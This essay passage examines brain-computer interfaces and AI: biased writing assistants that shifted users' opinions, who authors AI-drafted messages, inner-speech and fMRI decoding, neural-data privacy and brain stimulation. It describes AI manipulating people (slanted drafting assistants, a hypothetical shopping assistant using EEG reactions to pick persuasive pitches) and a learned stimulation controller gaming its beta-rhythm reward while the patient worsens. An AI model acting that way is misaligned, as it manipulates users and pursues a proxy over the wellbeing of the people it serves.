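Writing assistants are closer to Grok's role. In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a language-model assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. These participants were more likely to argue that side in their posts and to agree with it in a survey afterwards.

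Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran a follow-up study with 2,582 people, on topics that included the death penalty. Participants' views again moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice that its suggestions were biased. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect. The arguments in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift, so writing with the assistant seems to have influenced their views too.

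None of these experiments involved a BCI. Their participants could speak or type freely and had little at stake. The effect on a BCI user could be larger, because rejecting a suggestion takes more effort. It could also be smaller, because people who can produce only a few words a minute may choose them more carefully than paid volunteers do. Farahany argues that a chatbot that mediates everything a person says would shape who that person is. The writing experiments make some influence on opinions plausible, but they measured attitudes shortly after a single task, which is not enough to show that a person's identity would change.

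### Who is the author?

Bradford Smith considers the messages he endorses his own. He read the drafts, posted them and accepted responsibility for them. Most people already treat a speechwriter's text as the words of the politician who delivers it. This view also respects Smith as a speaker. Although Farahany worries about Grok, she writes that dismissing his messages as "not really him" would rob him of the agency he has fought to regain.

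In *Does AI Brain Implant Compromise Agency?*, Miletić and Gilbert (2020) consider implants that predict the best decision. They observe that the more precise the prediction, the less freedom a user who wants to be rational has to decide otherwise. They still think the device may support self-determination, because it lets the user choose among the best options for her goals. This holds only if the AI ranks options by her standards. A model can predict very accurately what most people would say and still be wrong about what a particular user wants.

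A user's endorsement of a draft is weaker evidence that she means it when rejecting the draft takes a lot of effort. The EEG speller user from the first section adds about eight correct letters a minute. Suppose her daughter asks how she is, and the language model drafts "I'm fine, thank you." She would rather say "I'm lonely today, can you stay a while?", but spelling that takes about five minutes, and accepting the draft takes six seconds. If she accepts it, her daughter learns only that she preferred the draft to five minutes of spelling. T15, whose speech implant averages 56 words a minute at home, could say the longer sentence in about nine seconds, so his accepting a draft would be much stronger evidence that he meant it.

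So whether a drafted message counts as the user's own depends partly on how fast the rest of the interface is. A final "Send?" prompt does little to help the woman with the speller unless she can also get a better message quickly.

The developer decides which drafts the user sees and in what order, so it arguably shares responsibility for the message. Farahany gives the example of a patient who tries to state his medical preferences while the AI adds treatment details he never mentioned. If he approves the text without noticing, it would be harsh to blame him alone for a mistake the product introduced. The case of the wrong block is similar because the engineers wrote the rule that selected it. In Smith's case, Musk controls the implant company, the chatbot and the social network. Tangermann asks whether Musk could be influencing Smith's answers, but offers no evidence that he is.

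It would be sensible to hold users responsible for what they had a fair chance to check and change, and developers for the rest. By that standard, Smith was responsible for the line about typing straight from his brain, because he could have deleted it. But what counts as a fair chance varies with the user's speed and fatigue, and the developer has the data on both as well as a reason to say that the user approved everything.

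People who rely on assistance can reply that all assisted communication shapes its content. Farahany acknowledges that email and text messages also influence how people express themselves. A carer who guesses the end of a sentence influences the message too, and so does a picture board that has a symbol for pain but none for boredom. If outside influence alone made a message inauthentic, nothing that many disabled people have ever said would count as their own.

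Slow communication also silences people. Before his implant, Smith used an eye tracker that worked only in low light, and he described himself as "stuck in a dark room". If a person needs three minutes to reply, the conversation may have moved on by then, so they stop making jokes or disagreeing. The suggestion about the carrots was an AI's idea, but it let Smith be funny while his friend was still waiting for an answer. This speed is a strong argument against taking drafting tools away from people like him. It is a much weaker defence of a tool with a hidden slant, because a fair draft would be just as fast.

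Smith would like a language model trained on his past writing that answers with his opinions and style. He would probably have to correct it less often. But readers found out that Grok was involved because the replies did not sound like a person typing, and a good imitation would remove that clue for his friends and perhaps for Smith himself. The model might also keep repeating an opinion after he had changed his mind.

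### An implant that became part of its user

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, came to regard her implant as part of herself. In 2010 she joined a trial of a device made by NeuroVista. Electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, and an algorithm estimated how likely a seizure was and warned her through a handheld unit. The device did not speak or move anything for her, but its warnings let her take medication in time, and she began to feel able to do things she had long avoided.

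Leggett told Frederic Gilbert, who studies the ethics of such implants, that the device "became me". NeuroVista later ran out of money, and she had to have the implant removed, although she and her husband tried to buy it. Afterwards she said, "I lost myself." Gilbert concluded that she had become a new person and that the company had owned that person's existence.

Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people from the trial, and the others did not all feel as Leggett did. Some described distress and a loss of control. For Leggett, though, asking whether she or the device had decided to take a pill would have made little sense. Someone who has spoken through the same AI for years might feel the same about the messages it helps them draft. They would then depend on the AI's maker for much of what they regard as their own voice.

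## What can be read from a brain that the person did not mean to share?

A speech implant keeps recording while its user is counting, reading or listening to someone. How much it could reveal depends on the kind of brain activity. Attempted speech is the easiest to decode, and the user wants other people to hear it. Inner speech produces similar signals, but the user may never have meant to share it. A device can estimate moods, attention and recognition without decoding any language.

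*The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech*, a review, notes that researchers have sometimes used "inner speech" to include trying to form words without making a sound, which is attempted speech. Inner and attempted speech involve different brain systems. T15 was attempting speech when he silently mouthed words for his implant to decode, so his low error rate isn't evidence that a device could decode his private thoughts.

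### Inner speech in the motor cortex

The best evidence on private thoughts comes from Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*. They studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex: T12 and T15, whose speech decoders appeared earlier; T16, a woman paralysed by a stroke; and T17, a man with ALS who can move only his eyes.

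The participants tried to say, imagined saying, heard and read seven short words. A simple classifier identified 97.9% of the words participant T12 tried to say and 72.6% of those she imagined saying. Guessing would have been right 14.3% of the time. For participant T16, the classifier did better on words she heard (92.1%) than on words she tried to say (80.0%). An implant might therefore pick up some of what other people say to its user, although telling seven words apart is far easier than following a conversation.

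An imagined word produced much the same pattern of activity as an attempted one, only weaker. In participant T12, the differences between words were about half as large for imagined speech as for attempted speech. This overlap makes leaks possible. Decoders trained only on attempted speech decoded imagined sentences better than chance for all three people tested.

Trying to speak also shifts overall neural activity in a consistent direction, which the researchers call the motor-intent dimension. They found it by taking the difference between the average activity for all the attempted words and the average for all the imagined words. It was present even in T17, who makes no visible movement when he tries to speak. A decoder can use it to tell attempted speech from imagined speech.

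Some users would welcome a device that decodes inner speech. Participants T12, T15 and T16 tried one that worked in real time, and preferred it because it took less effort. With a 50-word vocabulary, their word error rates were 24%, 14% and 33%. With 125,000 words, T15 and T16 had error rates between 26% and 54%, far higher than T15's error rate with attempted speech. Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that the team had since improved accuracy and speed in unpublished trials.

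### What leaked during silent counting

In those tests, the researchers told participants which sentences to imagine, but they also looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for. T12 memorised a row of three arrows, then moved a joystick in those directions. Before she moved, a decoder could partly predict the directions from activity in a speech area of her brain. It could not when she saw a single arrow or memorised a drawing of three lines. She had probably been repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. Decoding also improved when the researchers told her to remember the arrows in words rather than as a picture.

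T15 and T16 then looked at a grid of 100 coloured shapes and counted those of one kind, such as green circles. There were 10 to 20 to find, and nobody told the participants to count in words. The researchers limited the decoder to the numbers from one to twenty and had it choose each number independently of the previous one. The decoded numbers still tended to rise as the participants counted.

Restricting the decoder to numbers made the leak much easier to detect. With an ordinary 125,000-word language model, the system produced an average of only 0.45 number words per count for T15 and 2.0 for T16. A reader might have guessed from the output that T16 was counting, but could not have followed the count.

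Freer thoughts were even harder to decode. The researchers asked T15 and T16 to think of things such as a favourite film quote, and sometimes to clear their minds. The decoder's output averaged 22.3 words when T15 thought about something verbal and 5.8 when he tried to think of nothing. For T16, the averages were 9.3 and 4.6. Most of the text was gibberish. The researchers withheld it, partly for privacy and partly because they could not tell whether it matched what the participants had been thinking.

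T15 may have failed to stop thinking, which is difficult, or the decoder may have produced words from noise. Either way, the higher count for verbal thoughts suggests that inner speech affects the output, but it does not mean that the implant can follow a train of thought. Kunz and colleagues add that people differ in how much they think in words, and that some thoughts may never take a form that motor cortex electrodes could detect.

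### Training the decoder to ignore thoughts, and a password

One of the two safeguards Kunz and colleagues tested is for people who use attempted speech. The researchers added recordings of inner speech to the decoder's training data and labelled them as silence. On saved recordings, the retrained decoder output no words during inner speech and remained about as accurate on attempted speech. They have not yet verified this in live use.

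That method doesn't help someone who wants to communicate by inner speech, so the researchers also tried a password. The system displayed nothing until it detected the imagined phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which they chose because it has a distinctive series of sounds and rarely comes up. T12 imagined 40 sentences, once with the password and once without. The system correctly unlocked or stayed locked in 79 of the 80 trials. When it unlocked, it got 43% of the words in her sentences wrong, even with a 50-word vocabulary.

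With only 80 trials in one person, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. The sentences were also prompted, which is an easier test than a whole day of spontaneous thought. A user might unlock the system by accident if she had the film's title song stuck in her head.

The password prevents accidental output, but it does not stop the device from collecting inner speech. To detect the phrase, the software has to constantly decode what the user is imagining and withhold the result. Whoever controls the software could save that result or remove the lock. The first safeguard has a similar weakness, since the raw recordings still contain traces of inner speech and someone could train another decoder on them. Both methods protect users much better from embarrassing mistakes than from a dishonest manufacturer.

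### Stories from a brain scanner

Implants require surgery, which limits how many people they could expose. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin showed that a decoder could recover the gist of a story from fMRI scans, without an implant. Their three participants each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner. The researchers used these recordings to train a model to predict a person's brain activity from the words they heard. To decode a new story, a language model generated candidate next words, and the system kept the sequences whose predicted activity best matched the scan.

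The decoder paraphrased what participants heard. For "I don't have my driver's license yet", it produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet." Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people’s thoughts using brain scans* reports that 92% to 94% of the words were wrong in a strict comparison. But according to UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds* (2023), the text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. The decoder also worked when people silently imagined telling a story, and it could describe some events in silent films they watched.

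Science News Explores' *Neuroscientists use brain scans to decode people's thoughts* describes how participants could easily defeat the brain-scan decoder by ignoring the story and thinking about animals, doing maths problems or concentrating on a different story. The decoder also produced nonsense for people it had not been trained on. One expert told the Science Media Centre that it would probably be a very long time before anyone needed to worry about scanners detecting thoughts.

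Nobody could collect the 16 hours of training data without the person noticing, which seemed like strong protection in 2023. That protection has since weakened because decoders can be transferred from one person to another. *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024) describes how. Two people each listened to ten hours of stories, enough to train decoders for them. A third person watched 70 minutes of silent films that the other two had also seen. The researchers compared the three people's responses to the films and learned to convert the third person's brain activity into the corresponding activity in the other two brains. They could then use the existing decoders on it.

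With this method, decoding a new story scored 8.3 standard deviations above chance, compared with 15.3 for a decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data. The decoded text was less precise but still recovered some of the meaning. Airhart (2025) reports in *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia* that training for a new user takes about an hour. The method could help people with aphasia, a language disorder that can make it hard to follow the stories used in training.

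It also complicates consent. A volunteer who agrees to watch silent films in a scanner might reasonably assume the recordings have nothing to do with language. Tang and Huth warn that people may not realise what such data could later be used to decode. The volunteer must still cooperate by lying in the scanner and paying attention to the films.

Other results are less clear about how well decoding transfers between people. Wang (2025) reports a decoder that generalised across 159 participants and four languages. Outside groups should test this claim by giving the decoder noise in place of brain data. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that collecting more data from each person helped more than adding people. The study had only eight participants, so it cannot show what would happen with hundreds, but it suggests that a good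 decoder still depends heavily on data from the individual.

### Captions for scenes

Researchers have also begun to turn mental images into text. In 2025, Tomoyasu Horikawa published a method he called mind captioning. Volunteers watched short video clips during fMRI scans. A decoder used the scans to estimate a numerical summary of each clip's meaning. A language model then repeatedly replaced words in a draft caption until the caption's own summary came close to the estimate. The method also produced descriptions when volunteers recalled the clips. It did not need activity from the brain's main language areas, so it might one day help people whose language is impaired.

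*Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI* used decoders that work for both pictures and written descriptions, and extended them to imagined scenes. Its reviewers praised this extension but cautioned that someone who reads a description may picture the scene, and someone who sees a picture may silently describe it. The decoder could then succeed without finding a common code for pictures and words.

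Like the story decoder, these systems need a large scanner and a cooperative person. Someone asked to recall a particular clip is also much easier to decode than someone whose mind is wandering.

### Recognition, decisions and mood

Brain recordings can reveal information that a good card player would hide from the rest of the table. Scientific American describes recordings that Richard Andersen's team made from the parietal cortex of a person playing blackjack. Some neurons responded to the value of each card, others tracked the running total of the hand, and some became active when the player decided whether to take another card.

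Scalp EEG gives much less detail, but the P300, the response that spellers use to find a letter, can also reveal what a person recognises. In 2012, Ivan Martinovic and colleagues tested this with a cheap consumer headset. They showed volunteers pictures and numbers related to private information, such as their bank and PIN. The responses reduced uncertainty about this information by roughly 15% to 40% on average, compared with random guessing. For a question with ten equally likely answers, that is like narrowing the list to between four and seven.

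This attack works only if the attacker already knows what to ask and can show the person the possible answers. No consumer headset can covertly decode arbitrary thoughts. Even with laboratory EEG caps and cooperative volunteers, decoders often do no better on sentences than on noise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who want strict duties for companies in this field, also say current systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts.

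Consumer headsets and headphones instead estimate general states, such as alertness, focus, tiredness and anxiety. Companies sell the scores to people who want to meditate, train or work better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these estimates rough. Ramses Alcaide, whose company Neurable sells EEG headphones, told Scientific American that AI has made the recordings usable in everyday life. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but better software could well remove some of the noise from muscles and nearby electronics.

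Users often have little say over what happens to the recordings. In 2024, the Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit, analysed the data policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies. Nearly all the companies took complete control of users' data, and most could use it as they pleased, including by selling it. In 2018, Marcello Ienca, an ethicist in Munich, and his colleagues found that most consumer devices lacked secure channels for sharing data. He believes this is still true.

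Some laws now protect neural recordings. But Ienca and Nita Farahany worry more about companies combining the recordings with other personal data to infer things such as a user's mental health or political allegiance. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on medical brain interfaces, describes how access might spread gradually, with employers or insurers encouraging people to accept monitoring in the name of safety or productivity. A tired lorry driver might benefit from a warning but might also lose a shift because of a bad reading.

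### What an assistant could do with a reaction

A focus score is of limited use to an advertiser who receives it a month later, but an AI assistant could immediately relate the score to what it has just said and adjust what it says next. NeuroChat, the tutor that adapts its material to a student's engagement, already does this for the student's benefit. A shopping assistant could use the same method to find out which sales pitch works.

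The readings wouldn't need to be very accurate. Suppose a man's headphones detect which of two kinds of sales pitch holds his attention better, but are right only 55% of the time. If the assistant goes by the majority of 101 comparisons, it will be right about 84% of the time, and with 301 comparisons about 96%. This assumes that his preference is stable and that the errors are independent, so the real figures would probably be lower. But someone who talks to an assistant every day would give it many chances to compare.

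Companies already learn a lot from clicks, purchases and the time people spend looking at a page, and EEG might add little to that. The people who make the strongest predictions also have commercial or professional reasons to take the technology seriously. Tom Oxley of Synchron expects brain data, combined with other digital data, to reveal more and more about people's inner lives, and thinks a BCI might respond in ways that nudge their thinking. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer who builds brain models at the University of Southern California, is sceptical. She points out that a device can decode only what its training data allow, and those data are hard to obtain.

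Even a small addition could matter. The man can decide not to click on an offer and can keep a polite face while a salesman talks, but he has much less control over how his brain responds when something catches his attention. If the assistant records that response, it can learn what tempts or frightens him before he has decided whether to tell anyone, and use that knowledge to choose its next sentence.

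## What can an AI system put into a brain?

An AI assistant that has learned what tempts someone still has to reach them through words or pictures. Electrical stimulation can change brain activity directly, but so far only in crude ways. Depending on where the electrode is, it can make a person feel a touch, see a spot of light or tremble less, and it sometimes changes their mood, but nobody can use it to put a sentence or an opinion into their mind.

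An electrode stimulates the brain by passing small pulses of current into the tissue, which makes nearby neurons fire. It can't select neurons by their function, so each pulse activates many cells almost at once, along with fibres passing nearby. A real touch activates different cells in a particular order. The effect of a pulse therefore depends mostly on its location. A pulse that feels like pressure on the index finger in one brain area makes the person see a flash of light in another. Software, which may be an AI model, chooses which electrodes to use and sets the strength and timing of the pulses.

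| Method | What it affects | What people notice | How fine the control is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the touch cortex | Neurons around each tip | Pressure or tingling in the hand | Parts of single fingers, in a handful of strengths |
| Retinal implant | Surviving cells in the retina | Shapes and letters | 378 points in a 2 mm square |
| Electrodes in or on the visual cortex | Neurons around each contact | Spots of light | Tens of spots |
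| Deep brain stimulation | Tissue a few millimetres across | Easier movement, sometimes a change of mood | A few contacts on each wire |
| Focused ultrasound | A few cubic millimetres at best, often far more | Usually nothing, sometimes a faint sensation | Varies with the equipment and the skull |

### Touch

In 2021, a team at the University of Pittsburgh tested whether artificial touch helps with practical tasks. Nathan Copeland, who was paralysed in a car crash, controlled a robotic arm using electrodes in his motor cortex, and he had more electrodes in the brain area that handles touch. When the robot's fingers met an object, software turned the force on them into electrical pulses, with a stronger current for a firmer grip. Copeland told UPMC (2021), the hospital group involved, that the sensation wasn't natural and felt like "pressure and gentle tingle".

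He picked up a series of objects and poured water from one cup into another. His successful attempts took a median of 10.2 seconds with touch and 20.9 without it. Most of the difference was in the time between first contact with the object and lifting it, which fell from 13.3 seconds to 4.6. Fifteen of his 108 attempts with touch took less than five seconds, the standard for someone without a disability, compared with one of 108 without it.

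Touch made Copeland faster but did not increase the number of attempts he completed. In a second task, he moved an object across a table as many times as he could, and the increase in transfers with touch was small enough to be due to chance. Copeland knew when the stimulation was on, which might have made him more confident, but his control of the arm was no better on the days with stimulation. Practice is also an unlikely explanation, because his scores had barely changed over the previous two years.

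*Advances in neuroprostheses* reports that software can produce five to seven distinguishable strengths of touch by varying the current, and 10 to 20 by varying the frequency of the pulses, though the frequency experiments used monkeys. Using several electrodes together can convey more. In *Tactile Edges and Motion via Patterned Microstimulation of the Human Cortex* (*Science*, 2025), Valle, Alamari and colleagues simultaneously stimulated electrodes whose sensations lay in a row on the skin, and two people with spinal injuries felt an edge. One identified its orientation 85% of the time and the other 65%, compared with 33% for guessing.

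*Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* (2025) describes tests with three paralysed men who had electrodes in their brains. Stimulating the electrodes one after another felt like something sliding over the fingertip. Participants identified its direction from four options with 76% and 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. One of them could also tell apart patterns that felt like holding a pen, a can or a ball, with 79% accuracy. He was choosing from a short list, so this doesn't mean he could have recognised any object placed in a robot's hand. The paper describes the location and strength of sensations as reliable, but natural-feeling sensations as hard to produce.

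A false sensation of touch is already easy to produce. Suppose the woman who asked for water has such an implant, and the robot's fingers close on her glass. The pulses make her feel a firm grip, but the software could send the same pulses if the glass were slipping or not there. She would then have a false belief about the glass, and producing it would require no knowledge of how her brain stores beliefs. She could correct it by looking, as long as her view of the glass did not come through the same software.

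### Sight

The strongest recent results for artificial sight come from implants in the eye. Science Corporation's PRIMA system is for geographic atrophy, an advanced form of macular degeneration that destroys the light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina. Surgeons slide a chip under the damaged area. A camera in a pair of glasses records the scene, and a projector sends it to the chip as infrared light. The chip's 378 cells, each a tenth of a millimetre wide, turn the light into current that stimulates the surviving retinal cells.

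*Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025) reports a trial in which 38 people received the chip and 32 completed the tests a year later. Of those 32, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. The trial had no separate control group, and the company helped fund it. Nineteen participants had 26 serious adverse events between them. Most occurred within two months of surgery, and nearly all of those cleared up within another two months.

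Retinal Physician's *PRIMA Implant Shows Clinical Potential* reports average sight of about 20/400 with the device, meaning that users see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 400. Some participants read much smaller print by using the zoom in the glasses, so part of the benefit came from magnification. Participants also had to learn to aim their eyes so that the light hit the chip. In spring 2026 the company was still waiting for approval to sell the device in Europe.

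Electrodes in the visual cortex could help people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work, but they produce much rougher images. In 2021, Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported on a woman who had been blind for 16 years. With 96 electrodes in her visual cortex, she saw spots of light and could identify some letters and the edges of objects. In 2020, Michael Beauchamp and colleagues found that switching on all the electrodes along the shape of a letter tended to produce a formless blur. When they switched on the electrodes in sequence, as if tracing the letter on someone's palm, participants could recognise it.

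PRIMA users can read letters, so software could in principle add an assistant's message to the image from the camera. The user would read and judge it like any other text. Changes to the scene itself would be harder to detect, because the user might have no other central vision to check the image against if software removed a stair or changed the price on a label.

### A stimulator that adjusts itself

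Deep brain stimulation changes how a circuit works instead of conveying a sensation. For Parkinson's disease, surgeons often place the wire in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps regulate movement. The beta rhythm there, at 13 to 30 cycles a second, tends to be strong when patients are stiff and slow. An adaptive stimulator uses the strength of this rhythm as a biomarker, a measurement that stands in for these symptoms.

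A doctor might set the stimulator of a man with Parkinson's to keep beta between 10 and 20 on some convenient scale. Before his morning tablet, the device measures 28 and raises the current from 2.0 to 2.2 milliamps. The next reading is 23, so it raises the current to 2.4. The one after that is 18, so it leaves the current unchanged. An hour later the tablet takes effect and beta drops to 8. The device lowers the current, because strong stimulation on top of the drug can cause involuntary jerking movements.

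A learned policy replaces the doctor's two thresholds with a model that maps the recordings to a setting. Developers define a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to increase it. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes such learning as the dominant approach. That may be true in research, but the adaptive system the FDA approved for Parkinson's disease in 2025 uses thresholds.

In 2013, Simon Little and colleagues compared adaptive stimulation, run by a threshold controller, with constant stimulation in eight patients. Assessors who did not know which was running rated the improvement in movement about 27% greater with adaptive stimulation, even though it delivered current for less than half as long. In 2024, Carina Oehrn and colleagues tried adaptive stimulation with four people at home, and it roughly halved the time they spent with their most troublesome symptom. Her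 team used a brain rhythm faster than beta to guide the stimulation, because it tracked symptoms better while the stimulator was on.

Helen Bronte-Stewart and colleagues followed a larger group in 2025. They mainly tested whether patients had about as many good hours a day with adaptive stimulation as with constant stimulation, and most did. This is good evidence that people can live with adaptive stimulation, but it doesn't show that most would do better on it.

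### How the controller can succeed while the patient gets worse

Suppose a developer rewards a learned policy only for lowering the man's beta rhythm. The table gives invented values for three settings, with side effects such as slurred speech and jerking scored from 0 to 10.

| Current | Beta | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mA | 28 | 0 |
| 2 mA | 15 | 1 |
| 4 mA | 8 | 6 |

The policy chooses 4 milliamps, because 8 is the lowest beta available. By its own measure it has done very well, but the man can hardly make himself understood. The developer could subtract a penalty for side effects:

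reward = −(beta) − w × (side effects)

Here w is the weight of the penalty. The reward is −15 − w at 2 milliamps and −8 − 6w at 4, so the policy selects 2 milliamps over 4 once w exceeds 1.4. But if w exceeds 13, the policy selects 1 milliamp and leaves him stiff. A suitable weight exists, but the device can apply it only if it can measure the side effects, and an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus does not detect slurred speech.

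A limit on the current would rule out 4 milliamps, but beta can also fall for reasons other than relief. It drops when people move, and researchers have seen it drop during tremor. A controller that follows beta may therefore reduce the current just as the man's hand starts to shake, and a policy rewarded for low beta would earn no extra reward for stopping the shaking. Beta also falls in deep sleep, so a setting that made him drowsy all day might earn a high reward.

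*Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that a learned controller that keeps updating itself could gradually drift away from the behaviour its developers tested, and that neither patient nor doctor could see why it chose a particular setting. If the controller uses two fixed thresholds instead, the doctor can at least look them up.

Choosing a biomarker is even harder for depression, because no brain signal measures mood as directly as a sensor measures tremor. In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues described a closed-loop implant in one severely depressed woman. They first spent days finding a pattern of fast activity in her amygdala that accompanied her worst moods, and a site where stimulation relieved them. The device then delivered a short burst of stimulation whenever it detected the pattern. Her depression improved quickly and later went into remission. The result is encouraging,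 but a study of one patient without a long blinded comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the stimulation.

### Changes in mood and behaviour

Deep brain stimulation can change a person's mood within seconds. In 1999, Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. When doctors switched on an electrode contact slightly below the ones that relieved her symptoms, she began to cry and said that she no longer wanted to live. They switched it off, and her despair lifted within about 90 seconds.

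For a short time, the current seems to have changed what she sincerely believed about her life, though the doctors had not chosen those thoughts and could not have replaced them with others. No device is close to being able to write a particular belief into a brain, but doctors have already created, by accident, a mood in which certain beliefs come easily.

Longer-lasting changes are harder to deal with. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man who became manic under stimulation and whose mania did not respond to medication. He could move with the device on but needed to live in a psychiatric hospital, while with it off he was calm but so disabled that he needed a nursing home. His doctors asked him to choose between the two while the device was off, when they judged him competent, and he chose to have it on.

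Another Dutch patient, whom Mariska Mantione and colleagues described in 2014, received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some months later he developed a passion for Johnny Cash, whose music had never much interested him. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. Nobody had intended this effect, and nobody knows how to give another patient a taste for a chosen singer.

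Some patients like effects of brain stimulation that worry their doctors. In a case that Matthis Synofzik and colleagues published in 2012, a German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder felt happier as doctors raised the voltage, until the feeling became overwhelming. They chose a lower setting. The next day he asked for a little more happiness, and they refused. A learned policy that used his mood ratings as its reward would probably have raised the voltage.

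In the early 1970s, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, stimulated the brain of a young gay man to try to use such pleasure to make him attracted to women. When the man could stimulate himself by pressing a button, he pressed it as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session. Heath claimed success, but he had only one patient, no control condition and a strong wish to see a change. The experiment is a notorious abuse, and it provides very weak evidence that stimulation can instil a preference.

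Dramatic cases can also make these effects seem more common than they are. In 2006, Yasin Temel and colleagues reviewed studies of stimulation in the subthalamic nucleus, covering about 1,400 patients, and found depression in 8% and mania or a milder form of it in 4%. Parkinson's disease itself, or medication changes after surgery, probably caused some of those cases. In 2018, Frederic Gilbert, who interviewed Rita Leggett about losing her implant, and his colleagues argued that claims of personality change rest on few cases. For many patients, relief from severe symptoms is well worth the risk.

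### Ultrasound through the skull

Focused ultrasound, the method that Merge Labs and others hope to use, appears to change how readily neurons fire, partly by mechanically disturbing their membranes. In 2014, Wynn Legon and colleagues aimed a beam at the brain's touch area in healthy volunteers and found that the volunteers became slightly better at telling two nearby touches apart. The beam's focus was about 5 mm wide and 18 mm long, big enough to contain a huge number of neurons with different functions.

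Newer equipment is more precise. In 2025 a British team used a helmet with 256 ultrasound sources to affect a few cubic millimetres of tissue deep in the brain, and recorded a change in activity in the visual cortex. Wonhye Lee and colleagues reported in 2016 that some volunteers saw flashes of light when the researchers aimed ultrasound at the visual cortex. These effects are weaker and less specific than those of electrodes, and some may be indirect. In experiments on rodents, much of the brain's response came from the animals hearing the pulses.

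### A wish to move, and a movement that never happened

Surgeons have come closest to implanting an intention by electrically stimulating the brains of patients who were awake during surgery. *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, by Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009), describes seven people whose surgeons mapped their brains with an electrode before removing tumours. Stimulating the right parietal cortex made patients want to move their left hand, arm or foot, while stimulating the left made them want to move their lips or talk.

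Electrical stimulation of the brain has made some people want to move. With a stronger current, they believed that they had moved, although electrodes on their muscles recorded no activity. Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, quotes one man who felt a desire to lick his lips at low current. At higher current he said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?"

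Stimulating the premotor cortex, farther forward, had the opposite effect. Patients moved a limb or the mouth and firmly denied it. One flexed his wrist, fingers and elbow without noticing. In *Neural correlates of intention*, Gilron, Simon and Mukamel describe patients who felt an urge to move when another movement area, the supplementary motor area, was stimulated, and who then moved when the current increased. *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder* contrasts this uncontrollable urge with the parietal patients' feeling of wanting to move.

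Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu (2010), in *Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness*, offer an explanation that, like the theory of the sense of agency, is based on prediction. They argue that awareness of moving comes mainly from the brain's prediction of the movement. Sensations from the limb take about 70 milliseconds to arrive and usually confirm the prediction. If something secretly blocked the limb at the start, the person would briefly think the limb was moving and then notice the mismatch. Strong parietal stimulation may produce the prediction without the movement, but this doesn't fully explain why the missing sensations failed to correct the patients straight away.

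The experiment shows that electrical current alone can give someone a sincere but false belief about what they have just done. That matters for a BCI user who relies on the feeling of having acted to tell her own actions from the machine's. But the belief was brief, and it concerned the patient's own body. The surgeons could influence which body part it involved by moving the electrode, but they couldn't decide what the man thought he had said, and he didn't know what it was either.

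The evidence also comes from few patients, all with brain tumours that might have altered the surrounding tissue. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* found no sensation of movement when researchers stimulated a nearby part of the parietal cortex with magnetic pulses from outside the head. The pulse trains were much shorter and mostly missed Desmurget's sites, so this is not a failed replication, but it does suggest that the effect is hard to produce without surgery.

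Stimulation may also prevent an action. Desmurget, Richard and colleagues later found a parietal site where it blocked voluntary hand movements (*Selective Inhibition of Volitional Hand Movements*, 2018).

### Memory prostheses

Memory prostheses are meant to help the brain store information it is already receiving. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues tested such a device in eight people who, because of epilepsy, had electrodes in the hippocampus, an area essential for forming memories. For each person, a model learned how activity in one part of the hippocampus predicted activity in another when the person remembered a picture correctly. The researchers then stimulated the second part with the predicted pattern while the person looked at new pictures. Recall improved by about 35%.

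Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues took a simpler approach the same year with 25 patients. A decoder estimated how likely the patient was to remember the word on the screen, and the device stimulated the side of the brain only when that likelihood was low. Patients recalled about 15% more words. Timing and location matter a great deal. When Joshua Jacobs and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring area without a decoder in 2016, memory got worse.

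Brent Roeder, Hampson and colleagues came closer to writing specific content in 2024. For each of 14 people, they looked for a stimulation pattern that matched a category of picture, such as animals or buildings. Stimulation with these patterns improved or worsened people's memory of pictures in about a fifth of cases. Even if the patterns did correspond to categories, the device only affected memory of pictures the person had already seen.

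### Why nobody can write a belief

In 2013, Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues created a false memory in mice. They genetically engineered the mice so that neurons active while the animals were in one box would later respond to light. They then put the mice in a second box and gave them electric shocks while shining light into the hippocampus to reactivate those neurons. Back in the first box, where nothing bad had happened, the mice froze in fear. The researchers had linked a real memory of a place to a real shock rather than composing a memory from scratch, and they needed genetic changes and an optical fibre to do it.

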